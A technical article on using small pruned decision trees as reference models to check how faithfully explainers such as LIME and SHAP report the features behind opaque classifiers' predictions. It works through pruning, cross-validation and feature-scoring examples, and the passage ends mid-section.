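# Pruned decision trees as reference models for testing explanations of opaque classifiers

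## What is a transparent reference model, and why is one needed?

A decision tree is a model that sorts an input into a category through a series of yes-or-no tests. Pruning removes branches from the tree until a person can follow all of its tests. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies why machine-learning models produce their outputs, use pruned trees as reference models. Anyone can see which facts a small tree relied on, so a researcher can treat those facts as the correct answer when checking a method for explaining less readable models.

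Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan application. The bank then runs a second program, an explainer, which reports that income counted most against the applicant, followed by age. The applicant would like to know whether this is true, but nobody can look it up, because the network turned a few dozen numbers into one through a great many multiplications, and no step left a record of reasons. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

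The network here is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels ("grant" or "refuse"), usually by computing a probability for each. The items in the input, such as income or years at the present address, are its features. A classifier is opaque when a person cannot follow its computation from features to label. Neural networks are the usual example, though Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, also count sufficiently complex ensembles of trees. A person can follow every step of a transparent model, such as a small tree or a simple linear regression. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) includes both kinds among its baselines for tabular data, with the neural networks TabPFN-3 and TabTransformer as opaque models and a sparse decision tree as a transparent one.

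Explanations can also be local or global. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) defines a local explanation as one that scores the features behind a single prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant, and a global explanation as one that scores them for the model's predictions as a whole. The two can differ considerably, since age might matter greatly to a bank's model overall but not at all to its decision on one applicant.

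### How LIME and SHAP score features

Two explainers, LIME and SHAP, turn up in most of this literature. Both work on any classifier, because both need only its outputs.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method, gives a copy $z$ at distance $D$ from the original $x$ the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The linear model $g$ minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, where $f$ is the classifier, subject to a cap on the number of features with nonzero coefficients. These coefficients serve as the explanation, but they describe $g$ and not $f$, so *Explainable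 artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) advises checking how well the linear model mimics the classifier near the input being explained.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between the classifier's output for this input and its average output. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when one knows only the features in the subset $S$. The score of feature $i$, out of $M$ features in all, is its average contribution over every order in which the features could arrive:

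$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a classifier has only two features, income and age, and its average refusal probability is 0.30. Knowing an applicant's income raises this to 0.60, knowing their age raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.80. Income adds 0.30 if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added after age, so its score is the average, 0.35. Age adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added after income, so its score is 0.15. The scores sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.80 and 0.30. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions of SHAP usually approximate the scores.

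Each method is reasonable by its own standards, but those standards differ. Explainers regularly give conflicting accounts of the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. When LIME ranks income first and SHAP ranks age first, we can't tell from either calculation which ranking is correct.

### Why a person cannot simply judge the explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The paper argues that asking an expert, such as an experienced loan officer, which explanation is better measures only plausibility, when the test should measure faithfulness. The officer would have to understand the model already to judge faithfulness by inspection, and so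 would not need the explanation.

In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works. They also rule out the subtler test of whether explanations help people perform a task. An explainer for a text classifier could highlight random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with what the classifier used.

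*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes an ambiguity that also affects human judgement. If an explainer reports that the bank's network refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the explainer may be faulty, or the network may really be using the postcode. A reader who rejects the explanation as absurd may therefore be rejecting an accurate report of a bad model.

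A popular way to test an explanation without human judges is to delete the features that the explainer named and measure how much the classifier's output changes. But an application with its income field blanked out may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* avoids this problem by training new networks on the altered data, but it then no longer studies the original network. The results are also hard to interpret. A network trained with 90% of the inputs removed still reached 63.53% accuracy, against 76.68% on clean data. When so much of the input is redundant, a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the original network ignored the removed inputs.

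### Reading the answer off a tree

With a transparent model the question has an answer that anyone can check. Here is a made-up tree for predicting diabetes, with three splits:

```
glucose above 127?
  no  -> no diabetes
  yes -> body mass index above 30?
           no  -> no diabetes
           yes -> age above 40?
                    no  -> no diabetes
                    yes -> diabetes
```

A 52-year-old patient with a glucose reading of 150 and a body mass index of 34 passes all three tests and reaches the leaf labelled "diabetes". The sequence of splits from the root of the tree to that leaf is the patient's decision path. The features on the path (glucose, body mass index, age) form the reference set for this prediction, which one can use to grade an explainer's answer.

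A 61-year-old patient with a body mass index of 36 and a glucose reading of 110 reaches "no diabetes" after one split, so the reference set contains only glucose. A doctor might expect an explanation to mention this patient's weight and age, but an explanation that did so would be wrong by the standard of the decision path. If the data also included blood pressure, it would not belong to any reference set, since no split uses it.

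Real medical trees can be read the same way. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes a heart disease tree in which an abnormal result at one split leads to a check of how many major vessels are visible under fluoroscopy. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) calls trees intrinsically interpretable because the route from root to leaf is explicit.

Jacovi and Goldberg distrust the phrase "inherently interpretable" because researchers once applied it to attention weights (the numbers by which some neural networks weight parts of their input), and later work cast doubt on that claim. Their warning is fair, but it doesn't seem to apply to a three-split tree. The tree's decision path is the entire computation, not just one part of it as attention weights are, and a sceptic can redo it by hand. The same is true in principle of a tree with 3,000 splits, but nobody could take in a tree that large,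 which is one reason for pruning.

### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Papers on explanation often call the correct answer the "ground truth", but the term has two meanings, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. It can refer to the features that are responsible for the label in the world, or to the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship.

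An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much a classifier's basis for a label can differ from what makes the label correct. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Anatomy and descent make an animal a wolf, but this classifier relied on snow. An explainer that pointed to the snow would therefore describe the model correctly. Pointing to the muzzle would be useless for finding the fault, even though it would be right about wolves.

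Faithfulness concerns the model, so the reference set must contain the features the model actually uses. In tests with specially built datasets, the experimenter knows which features generate the labels, trains a classifier on the data, and assumes that an accurate classifier must have learned to use those features. Dembinsky and colleagues identify this as the central assumption of such tests, and note that a classifier may instead learn a spurious correlation. A decision tree does not require this assumption, because the experimenter can inspect it to see which features it uses.

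Conversely, a simple model can closely match a network but describe the real data poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple models to the outputs of neural networks that predict a number. Some copied their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Same answer, different reasons

Suppose that in a bank's records, everyone who earns less than £20,000 rents and everyone else owns a home. One model refuses low earners, and another refuses renters. The two models make the same decision on every record, although they use different features. They would differ only on a kind of applicant who isn't in the records, such as a retired homeowner on a small pension.

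Velmurugan and colleagues distinguish external from internal fidelity. External fidelity is how closely the prediction implied by an explanation matches the model's prediction. Internal fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model's decision-making, such as the weight it gives each feature or the path it follows through a tree. The refused applicant needs an explanation with internal fidelity, because to get a different outcome next year they have to know which fact to change.

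External fidelity is much easier to measure than internal fidelity, because it only requires running both models and counting how often they agree. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls internal fidelity notably hard to assess, and researchers have favored the easier measure. For simple models that imitate opaque ones, Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 papers proposing measures of agreement in output and three proposing measures of agreement in reasoning.

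Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They aim to make this assumption explicit, and leave its merits for later discussion. The example of the renters and low earners is a counterexample if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on the available data, as it always does in practice.

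### Three designs

There are three ways to put a tree to work as a reference model, and they ask the reader to believe quite different things.

In a direct test, the researcher applies the explainer to the tree as though the tree were opaque, then compares the result with the features the tree used. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) does this for models that rank search results. Researchers who use this design assume that an explainer that succeeds or fails on a tree will do the same on the opaque models people actually want explained.

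With a transferred reference, the researcher trains a tree and an opaque model on the same labelled data, then uses the tree's features to evaluate explanations of the opaque model. This assumes that two models which learned the same task from the same data rely on the same features. One example is a student project at the University of Bologna, APICe's *LIME vs SHAP Comparing ML explanation techniques*, whose plan is to explain several models with LIME and SHAP, then compare each explanation with a baseline from a decision tree or a random forest (an ensemble of many trees).

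Published work makes the same inference with less readable reference models. *A copula-based visualization technique for a neural network* (2020) finds that its importance scores for a neural network are consistent with those of a random forest, and concludes that the technique can recover what matters in the network. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) is more careful about a similar match. A random forest and a logistic regression both ranked chest pain and an electrocardiogram measure highly for heart disease, and the review takes this as a sign of consistency in which variables matter within the dataset. The evidence supports this claim about the data better than it supports the 2020 paper's claim about the network.

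A surrogate tree learns from the opaque model's outputs instead of the true labels, so it copies the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built one for a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. They explicitly assume that if the tree approximates the opaque model well, it mirrors that model's computation, which again infers internal fidelity from external fidelity.

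The direct test compares explanations with a correct explanation that is beyond dispute, but only for a transparent model, which doesn't need explaining. Explanations of the opaque model can be tested against a transferred reference or a surrogate tree, but these provide only a guess at the correct explanation.

Surrogate trees are the oldest of these ideas, going back at least to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1995. The direct test began as a short experiment in the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of books and DVDs, and kept the models small enough that no prediction used more than 10 features. They called those features the "gold set" and counted how many of them each explainer recovered. LIME recovered over 90%. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*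 later judged that, of the earlier evaluations it reviewed, this one's gold features came closest to a ground truth.

The practice now has a standard name, the "white box model check". It is one of 41 groups into which Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures of explanation quality proposed in 362 publications. The group contains 12 papers, the earliest by Ribeiro and colleagues, while the group for comparison with annotated or synthetic datasets contains 119. The online catalogue, hosted by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists linear regressions, additive models, small neural networks with hand-set parameters, and decision trees as the transparent models in use. Dembinsky and colleagues class the check among the measures that require a specially arranged setting. They recommend such measures mainly to researchers assessing an explainer in general, and consider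 them less suitable for someone with one fixed application to explain, such as the bank.

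## How is the tree's size chosen by pruning and cross-validation?

A reference tree has to be small enough to read, and the limit on its size is called its complexity budget. A researcher can set the budget by hand, for instance by allowing at most five splits between the root and any leaf, or set it from the data. The standard data-based method, from Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone's 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, is to grow a tree that is much too large, cut it back in stages, and keep the version that predicts new cases best. The choice of size affects accuracy, as it does for any classifier, but in a reference model it also affects the correct answer that explanations are tested against, because cutting off a branch can remove a feature from the reference set.

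### Growing the tree

A tree-growing program starts with all the training cases in one group. It tries every feature at every threshold, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the search inside each of the two new groups. The search is greedy because it takes the best split at each step and never revises an earlier one. Finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always solves such problems. *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, explains that practical programs therefore rely on greedy search and can't guarantee the best tree.

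The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity. If a share $p_k$ of the cases in a group belongs to class $k$, the group's impurity is

$$G=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

The impurity $G$ is the chance of mislabeling a case drawn at random from the group if we label it with the class of a second case drawn the same way. It is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. The score of a split is the impurity of the original group minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their sizes.

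Gini impurity registers useful splits that counting errors misses. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019), a guide to a tree-growing package for the statistical language R, gives an example where 80% of the cases belong to class 1. A split divides them into a group with 54% in class 1 and another with 100%. Both groups still get the label 1, so the number of errors stays the same even though one group is now pure. The Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to about 0.22.

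Here is a made-up example with 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 repaid their loans and 40 did not. The bank has four features for each of them, called x1 to x4. The impurity of the whole group is 0.48. Splitting on x1 gives a group of 55 with an impurity of 0.17 and a group of 45 with an impurity of 0.35. Their weighted average is 0.25, and if no other split does better, x1 becomes the root. The full tree has five leaves:

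```
x1?
  low  (50 repaid, 5 unpaid): x2?
          low  -> "repaid"   (49 repaid, 3 unpaid)
          high -> "unpaid"   (1 repaid, 2 unpaid)
  high (10 repaid, 35 unpaid): x3?
          low  -> "unpaid"   (1 repaid, 28 unpaid)
          high (9 repaid, 7 unpaid): x4?
                  low  -> "repaid"   (8 repaid, 2 unpaid)
                  high -> "unpaid"   (1 repaid, 5 unpaid)
```

Each leaf predicts its majority class, and the tree gets 8 of the 100 borrowers wrong.

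Growing the whole tree first and cutting it back afterwards avoids missing useful splits that come after weak ones. On the right-hand side of this tree, the x3 split reduces the errors only from 10 to 8, but it makes the x4 split possible, which removes four more. A program that required every split to remove at least three errors would have stopped before x3 and never tried x4.

### Cutting it back

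Cost-complexity pruning puts a price on every leaf. The cost of a tree $T$ is

$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha|T|$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training cases it gets wrong, $|T|$ is its number of leaves, and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. When leaves are free, the full tree is cheapest. As the price rises, some branches stop being worth their leaves.

Let $T_t$ be the branch that starts at node $t$, and let $R(t)$ be the share of errors that would occur at $t$ if it became a leaf. Replacing the branch with a leaf adds $R(t)-R(T_t)$ in errors and saves $|T_t|-1$ leaves. The price at which the two balance is

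$$g(t)=\frac{R(t)-R(T_t)}{|T_t|-1}$$

The node with the smallest value is the weakest link, and pruning starts there.

In the borrower tree, the x2 node separates out three borrowers and avoids one error. Turning it into a leaf would add that error and save one leaf, giving a value of 0.01. Turning the x4 node into a leaf would add four errors and save one leaf (0.04). Removing the whole right-hand branch, with both x3 and x4, would add six errors and save two leaves (0.03). Reducing the tree to its root would raise the errors from 8 to 40 and save four leaves (0.08). The x2 node has the lowest value, so pruning removes it first.

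The remaining four-leaf tree makes 9 errors. The x4 node still has a value of 0.04 and the right-hand branch 0.03, while the root's value has risen to about 0.10. The right-hand branch is now the weakest link, so pruning removes the x3 and x4 splits together when the penalty per leaf reaches 0.03. This leaves a single split on x1 and 15 errors. When the penalty reaches 0.25, pruning removes that split too, and the tree becomes a single leaf that predicts "repaid" for everybody.

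Therneau and Atkinson cite a proof in the 1984 book that, as the penalty per leaf rises, each best tree is always a pruned version of the one before. A program therefore needs to compare only a few trees rather than every possible pruning. But the sequence can skip sizes, as it does here. A three-leaf tree that splits on x1 and x3 would make 13 errors. Its penalized error is lower than the four-leaf tree's only when the penalty is above 0.04, and lower than the two-leaf tree's only when the penalty is below 0.02. No penalty meets both conditions, so the three-leaf tree is never the best. This procedure therefore can't produce x1 and x3 as a reference set, whatever the cross-validation results.

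That result depends on how the software measures error. Scikit-learn uses the impurity of the leaves for $R(T)$ instead of the share of errors. On the borrower tree this gives the x4 node a value of 0.030 and the right-hand branch 0.044, so x4 is pruned before x3 and the three-leaf tree does enter the sequence. The R package rpart keeps the share of errors but expresses the penalty as a fraction of the root's error. With a penalty of 0.05, pruning the borrower tree leaves only x1 under the original formula, x1 and x3 in scikit-learn, and x1, x3 and x4 in rpart. Anyone who wants to reproduce a reference set therefore needs to know the software as well as the penalty.

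### Choosing the price by cross-validation

Training errors can't be used to choose the penalty on tree size, since the full tree always makes the fewest. Cross-validation estimates how well the tree pruned with each penalty would classify new cases. Therneau and Atkinson describe the steps as follows.

The program first grows and prunes a tree on all the data, which gives the range of penalties on tree size over which each subtree is best. It represents each range by the geometric mean of its two ends. For the borrower tree, these penalties are 0, 0.017, 0.087 and infinity. The program then divides the 100 borrowers into ten groups of ten. Leaving out one group at a time, it grows a new tree on the other 90 borrowers, prunes it at each of the four penalties, and counts the errors on the ten it left out. It adds up the errors over the ten groups to get each penalty's error rate on borrowers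 not used to grow the trees. Finally, it uses these error rates to choose a penalty and applies it to the tree grown on all 100 borrowers. Ten groups are usually enough, and leaving out one case at a time takes too long on all but small datasets.

Suppose that the borrower data give these results:

| Leaves | Features in the tree | Training errors | Price of a leaf | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
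| 5 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 8 | below 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | x1, x3, x4 | 9 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | x1 | 15 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | none | 40 | 0.25 or more | 0.41 |

The lowest error belongs to the four-leaf tree, which gives a reference set of x1, x3 and x4.

But an error rate from 100 cases is imprecise. The standard error of 0.15 is $\sqrt{0.15\times0.85/100}$, or about 0.036, which is larger than the gap between the four-leaf and two-leaf trees. According to Therneau and Atkinson, the error usually drops steeply as trees grow, stays level for a while and then climbs slowly. Which tree on the level stretch has the lowest error can be close to random. They recommend the one-standard-error rule, which selects the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Here the limit is 0.186. The trees with five, four and two leaves fall below it, so the rule selects the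 two-leaf tree, and the reference set contains only x1.

### Good predictions and the right features

Suppose an explainer names x1, x3 and x4. Its precision, the share of the named features that belong to the reference set, is 1 if the reference is the four-leaf tree and 1/3 if it is the two-leaf tree. Both trees come from the same data by a reasonable rule, and their cross-validated errors differ by two borrowers in a hundred.

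Neither rule is wrong, because neither was designed to find a correct list of features. Cross-validation measures how often trees misclassify new cases. Pruning keeps a feature if it prevents enough errors to outweigh the penalty for its leaves, and may remove one that matters to only a few borrowers. The cross-validation figure of 0.15 describes ten other trees pruned with the same penalty per leaf, not the final tree. Those trees may have split on other features, since small changes in the data can produce a very different tree.

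The choice of tree size may matter less for a single prediction. The 55 borrowers with a low x1 have the same decision path in both trees, and it contains only x1. The reference set changes for the other 45. In the four-leaf tree, the path contains x1 and x3 for 29 of them and all three features for 16.

Therneau and Atkinson adapt an example from the 1984 book in which the experimenter knows the right features in advance. A faulty display shows the digits 0 to 9 with seven lights, each of which is wrong one time in ten. Seventeen other lights around it flash at random. The program has to learn from 200 readings to recognise the digit.

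The largest tree, with 27 splits, had the lowest cross-validated error, with 63 of 200 readings wrong. It used all seven real lights and eight of the random ones. The one-standard-error rule selects a tree with ten splits (nine in the guide's text, but ten in its output and plot) and 67 wrong readings. That tree used none of the random lights, but it also left out the sixth real light, which is off only for the digit 2. The two trees therefore differed by only four wrong readings but used 15 and six features, and neither used exactly the seven real ones.

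The guide reports that this way of pruning very reliably screened out pure noise in simulations, and the ten-split tree is consistent with that. But screening out noise is easier than keeping every feature that matters. The missing sixth light shows that a tree can exclude the noise and still leave out a relevant feature.

The same guide also analyses real data from 146 patients with stage C prostate cancer. The disease progressed after surgery in 54 of them, so always predicting "no progression" makes 54 errors. The pruned tree with the fewest cross-validation errors has four splits and makes 52. It uses the tumour's grade, the share of its cells in a growth phase, and the pattern of its DNA. The standard error is about six patients, so the one-standard-error rule selects a tree with no splits. The reference set therefore contains three features if the tree is chosen by lowest cross-validation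 error, but is empty under the one-standard-error rule.

This example also shows how a close substitute can keep a feature out of the tree. The root split uses tumour grade, which scored 10.4, while the Gleason grade, another rating of the tumour, scored 8.4. The Gleason grade appears nowhere in the tree, even before pruning, although the best split on it would have sent 126 of the 146 patients the same way as the split on tumour grade. The importance scores that rpart calculates also count such substitutes, and they rank the Gleason grade third out of six features. Another model could easily rely on the Gleason grade, and a correct explanation of that model would then be counted as wrong if the reference set contained only the features used in the tree's splits.

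### Budgets that are too small or too large

How much damage a badly chosen budget does depends on which model the researcher wants to explain.

In a direct test, the features the tree splits on are the correct answer, however the researcher chose its size. If the 27-split tree for the digit display uses a random light, an explainer that names that light is right. A badly chosen size can only make the test uninformative. In the two-leaf borrower tree, every borrower's decision path tests only x1, so an explainer that named x1 without looking at the individual would get a perfect score.

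At the other extreme, a tree that splits on every available feature can't be used to detect an explainer that names too many features, at least when the reference set includes every feature the tree uses. DFKI's catalogue accordingly recommends accuracy, precision and recall for transparent models that use only a limited subset of the features.

A subtler problem is that long decision paths often contain features the prediction does not need. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) compared paths with minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the same prediction, meaning that dropping any value would lose the guarantee. They proved that a path can be arbitrarily larger than such a set. On a wide range of public datasets, they found that most trees had paths with surplus features.

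The four-leaf borrower tree also has a redundant condition on one of its paths. Ten borrowers reach the leaf for high x1, high x3 and low x4, where the prediction is "repaid". But the tree also predicts "repaid" for everyone with a low x1, so x1 makes no difference once we know that x3 is high and x4 is low. An explainer that left out x1 for these ten borrowers would score lower against the decision path, although the omission is arguably justified. Pruning the tree to two leaves removes this problem, but also most of what the tree can test.

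With a transferred reference, the tree's size can make the reference set wrong. Suppose a neural network predicts repayment from x1, x3 and x4, and an explainer reports exactly those features. If the researcher applies the one-standard-error rule to the tree, the explainer's precision drops from 1 to 1/3, though neither the network nor the explanation has changed. A tree that is too large can add features the network doesn't use. For a network that uses only the seven real lights, the 27-split tree would add eight random lights to the reference set, so a perfect explanation could recover at most 7 of the 15 features. Cross-validation helps avoid the worst of both errors, but it can't show which features the network uses because it doesn't involve the network.

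For a surrogate tree, the relevant error is disagreement with the opaque model. A tree that is too small copies the model badly, and its features describe only the coarsest part of what the model does. A larger tree generally copies the model better but is harder to read. According to scikit-learn, a tree's predictions are constant within each leaf, so it can follow a smooth boundary only in steps, using many small splits.

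Cross-validation may also favour large surrogate trees. Pruning removes splits that fit noise in the labels, such as a default by a reliable borrower who lost their job. A deterministic opaque model's labels have no such noise, and the researcher can query it for as many labels as they like. Extra splits may therefore keep reducing the cross-validated error long after the tree has become unreadable, in which case someone has to set the size limit by hand.

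### The budgets researchers have used

In their test on book and DVD reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues set the limit of ten features per prediction by hand, and they also let each explainer name ten. An explainer could therefore recover every feature the tree used for any review. If a tree had used 30 words for a review, a list of ten could have recovered at most a third of them.

A cap on features per prediction does little to determine the size of the whole tree. A depth limit of ten would satisfy the cap, because a path with ten splits can use at most ten features, but a tree of that depth can have up to 1,024 leaves. Pruning a deeper tree until no path used more than ten features would also satisfy the cap, but would probably produce a different tree. The paper doesn't state which method was used, and neither do the instructions for *lime experiments*, the code behind the paper. The command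 for this experiment takes a dataset, a type of model and an explainer, but has no setting for the tree's size.

In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) limited the tree's depth to five, which allows at most 32 leaves. Their explainer, MACEM, looks for a minimal set of feature values that is enough to keep a prediction and for a small change that would reverse it. They trained each tree on a random 75% of the data, explained its predictions for the other 25%, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. To compare an explanation with the features in the tree, they took as many of the explainer's top features as there were steps in the tree's path.

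A limit of five splits can make the test much easier on one dataset than on another. Of the five datasets in that paper, one on spinal disorders has six features, and one on how molecules smell has 4,869. If a path uses five of the six features in the spinal dataset, any list of five features will contain at least four of them. Picking the right five out of 4,869 by chance is nearly impossible.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked a finance expert and a neuroscientist to look at their trees, and both found the chosen features reasonable. This is some evidence that the trees describe credit and smell sensibly, which would help a transferred reference but isn't needed for a direct test. The paper reports the same feature score for a random forest of 100 trees, but it defines the score using the features in "the tree" and doesn't specify which tree that is for a forest.

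Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations*, give no limit on depth, leaves or features, and do not mention pruning. They trained decision trees on public datasets and took the features on each decision path as the true explanation. They point out that a tree may use every feature while a single path uses only a few, so using paths somewhat limits the number of features in each explanation.

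The size of such a tree depends partly on the software. By default, rpart does not split a group with fewer than 20 cases and requires about seven cases in every leaf. Under those settings, the borrower tree would have neither its x4 split, which divides 16 borrowers, nor its x2 split, which leaves three borrowers on one side. Scikit-learn's default settings are much more permissive. In scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning*, an unpruned tree trained on a breast cancer dataset classifies every training case correctly but only 88% of the test cases.

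These differences make it risky to compare scores between papers. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* examined an earlier claim that explanations become more accurate as decision paths get deeper. This held only when the reference ranked features by how often they occurred on the path and the score used Euclidean distance. Depth made no clear difference when the score used rank correlation or the area under a curve, or when the reference ranked features by how much they reduced impurity. The paper does not explain the pattern. With the frequency ranking and Euclidean distance, a researcher could get better scores for the same explainer just by testing it on a deeper tree.

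None of these direct tests reports choosing the reference tree by cross-validation. Ribeiro and colleagues used cross-validation to set up LIME and a rival explainer, and Dhurandhar and colleagues used it to set the parameters of MACEM, but both groups fixed the size of the tree themselves. Cross-validated pruning is standard for trees that make predictions. There are good reasons to extend it to trees that serve as a transferred reference, but these papers are not precedents for doing so.

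### Keeping test data out of the choice

Choosing a tree's size can lead to leakage, in which information from the test cases influences a model or a setting and makes the results look better than they should. The breast cancer example from scikit-learn prunes the tree using many different complexity penalties, measures the accuracy of each version on the test cases, and picks 0.015 as the penalty with the highest accuracy. That is fine as a demonstration of pruning, but if a researcher quoted that accuracy as the tree's performance on new patients, the figure would probably be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The cross-validated error of 0.15 in the borrower example has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since it is the lowest of four errors.

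Nested cross-validation deals with this by measuring error on data that played no part in choosing the tree's size. The researcher divides the data into, say, five outer parts and sets one aside. Using only the other four, they grow a tree, find the candidate complexity penalties, run ten-fold cross-validation to choose among them, and prune the tree. They then test the pruned tree on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each of the five parts and average the five error rates. Each round requires ten trees for the inner cross-validation and one for the final pruning, so the full procedure requires 55 trees.

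The average is a fair estimate of how well this way of choosing trees works, but it does not measure the performance of any one tree, because the five rounds may well produce five different trees. To obtain the reference tree, the researcher runs the inner procedure once more on all the data. It is still worth checking which features the other five trees use. If x1 appears in all five and x4 in only two, there is little reason to penalise an explainer for leaving out x4.

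A direct test does not need most of this, because it does not depend on the tree's accuracy. Accuracy matters a great deal for a transferred reference, because it is part of the argument that the tree and the opaque model have learned the same thing. An inflated accuracy figure makes that argument look stronger than it is.

A researcher fitting a surrogate tree should also use cases that the opaque model did not see in training. Suppose a neural network has memorised the correct labels of its 100 training borrowers. A tree fitted to its outputs on those borrowers would be identical to one fitted to the true labels, so the researcher would have a transferred reference but believe it was a surrogate tree.

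Leakage can also enter through the explainer, because an explainer tuned on the test trees would have an advantage it could never have on an opaque model. Jia and colleagues explain that ordinary nested validation is awkward here because, in real use, nobody has the true explanations needed to tune an explainer on the data at hand. They therefore tuned theirs on four datasets where the true explanations were available from a transparent model, then applied the same settings to all the datasets in their evaluation, which included none of those four. Their method creates artificial neighbours around each case, and through this tuning they chose 500 per case.

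Researchers could also choose the tree's size to get the result they want. A researcher whose explainer tends to name three features could report its precision against the four-leaf borrower tree, and a competitor could report it against the two-leaf tree. Each could defend the choice by citing an accepted rule. To prevent this, they would have to fix the pruning rule, the software and its settings before running any explainer, and preferably also report the scores for the neighbouring trees in the sequence.

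## Which of the tree's features count as important, and how is an explanation scored?

So far the reference set has been the list of features on an input's decision path. That list shows which features the tree tested, but LIME and SHAP score every feature, and grading those scores requires knowing how much each feature mattered to the tree. Researchers have at least five defensible ways to measure this, and these methods give different results even on a tree with four leaves.

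### Five readings of one decision path

Here is the four-leaf borrower tree again, with the number of past borrowers at each point who repaid:

```
x1?  (60 of 100 repaid)
  low  (50 of 55) -> "repaid"
  high (10 of 45): x3?
          low  (1 of 29) -> "unpaid"
          high (9 of 16): x4?
                  low  (8 of 10) -> "repaid"
                  high (1 of 6)  -> "unpaid"
```

One example borrower, Dana, has a high x1, a high x3 and a low x4. The tree labels her "repaid" and estimates her probability of repayment at 0.80, compared with an average of 0.60.

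In the simplest reading, every feature on Dana's path is important and all others are unimportant. This gives x1, x3 and x4, unranked. Velmurugan and colleagues rank the features by their position on the path and by how often they appear there. Ranking by position puts x1 first, then x3, then x4. Frequency alone leaves the three tied, since Dana's path tests each of them once.

A feature's impurity reduction, which most software labels "gain", is the sum of the drops in Gini impurity at its splits, each multiplied by the share of cases that reach the split. The x1 split lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.246, so x1 gets 0.234, while x3 gets 0.057 and x4 gets 0.030. This measure describes the whole tree, so Dana gets the same three numbers as the 55 borrowers whose path never reaches x3.

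Path contributions credit each feature on a person's path down the tree with the change in output at its split. Dana's estimate starts at the average of 0.60, falls to 0.222 after x1, rises to 0.563 after x3 and ends at 0.80 after x4. The contributions are −0.378, +0.340 and +0.238, which add up to 0.20, the difference between Dana's final estimate and the average. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, call this the Saabas method, after the person who proposed it.

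The name of a measure does not always match its calculation. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* describes one of its references as the change in impurity along the path, but also states that these changes, added to the average output, equal the tree's prediction. That is true of path contributions but not of changes in impurity.

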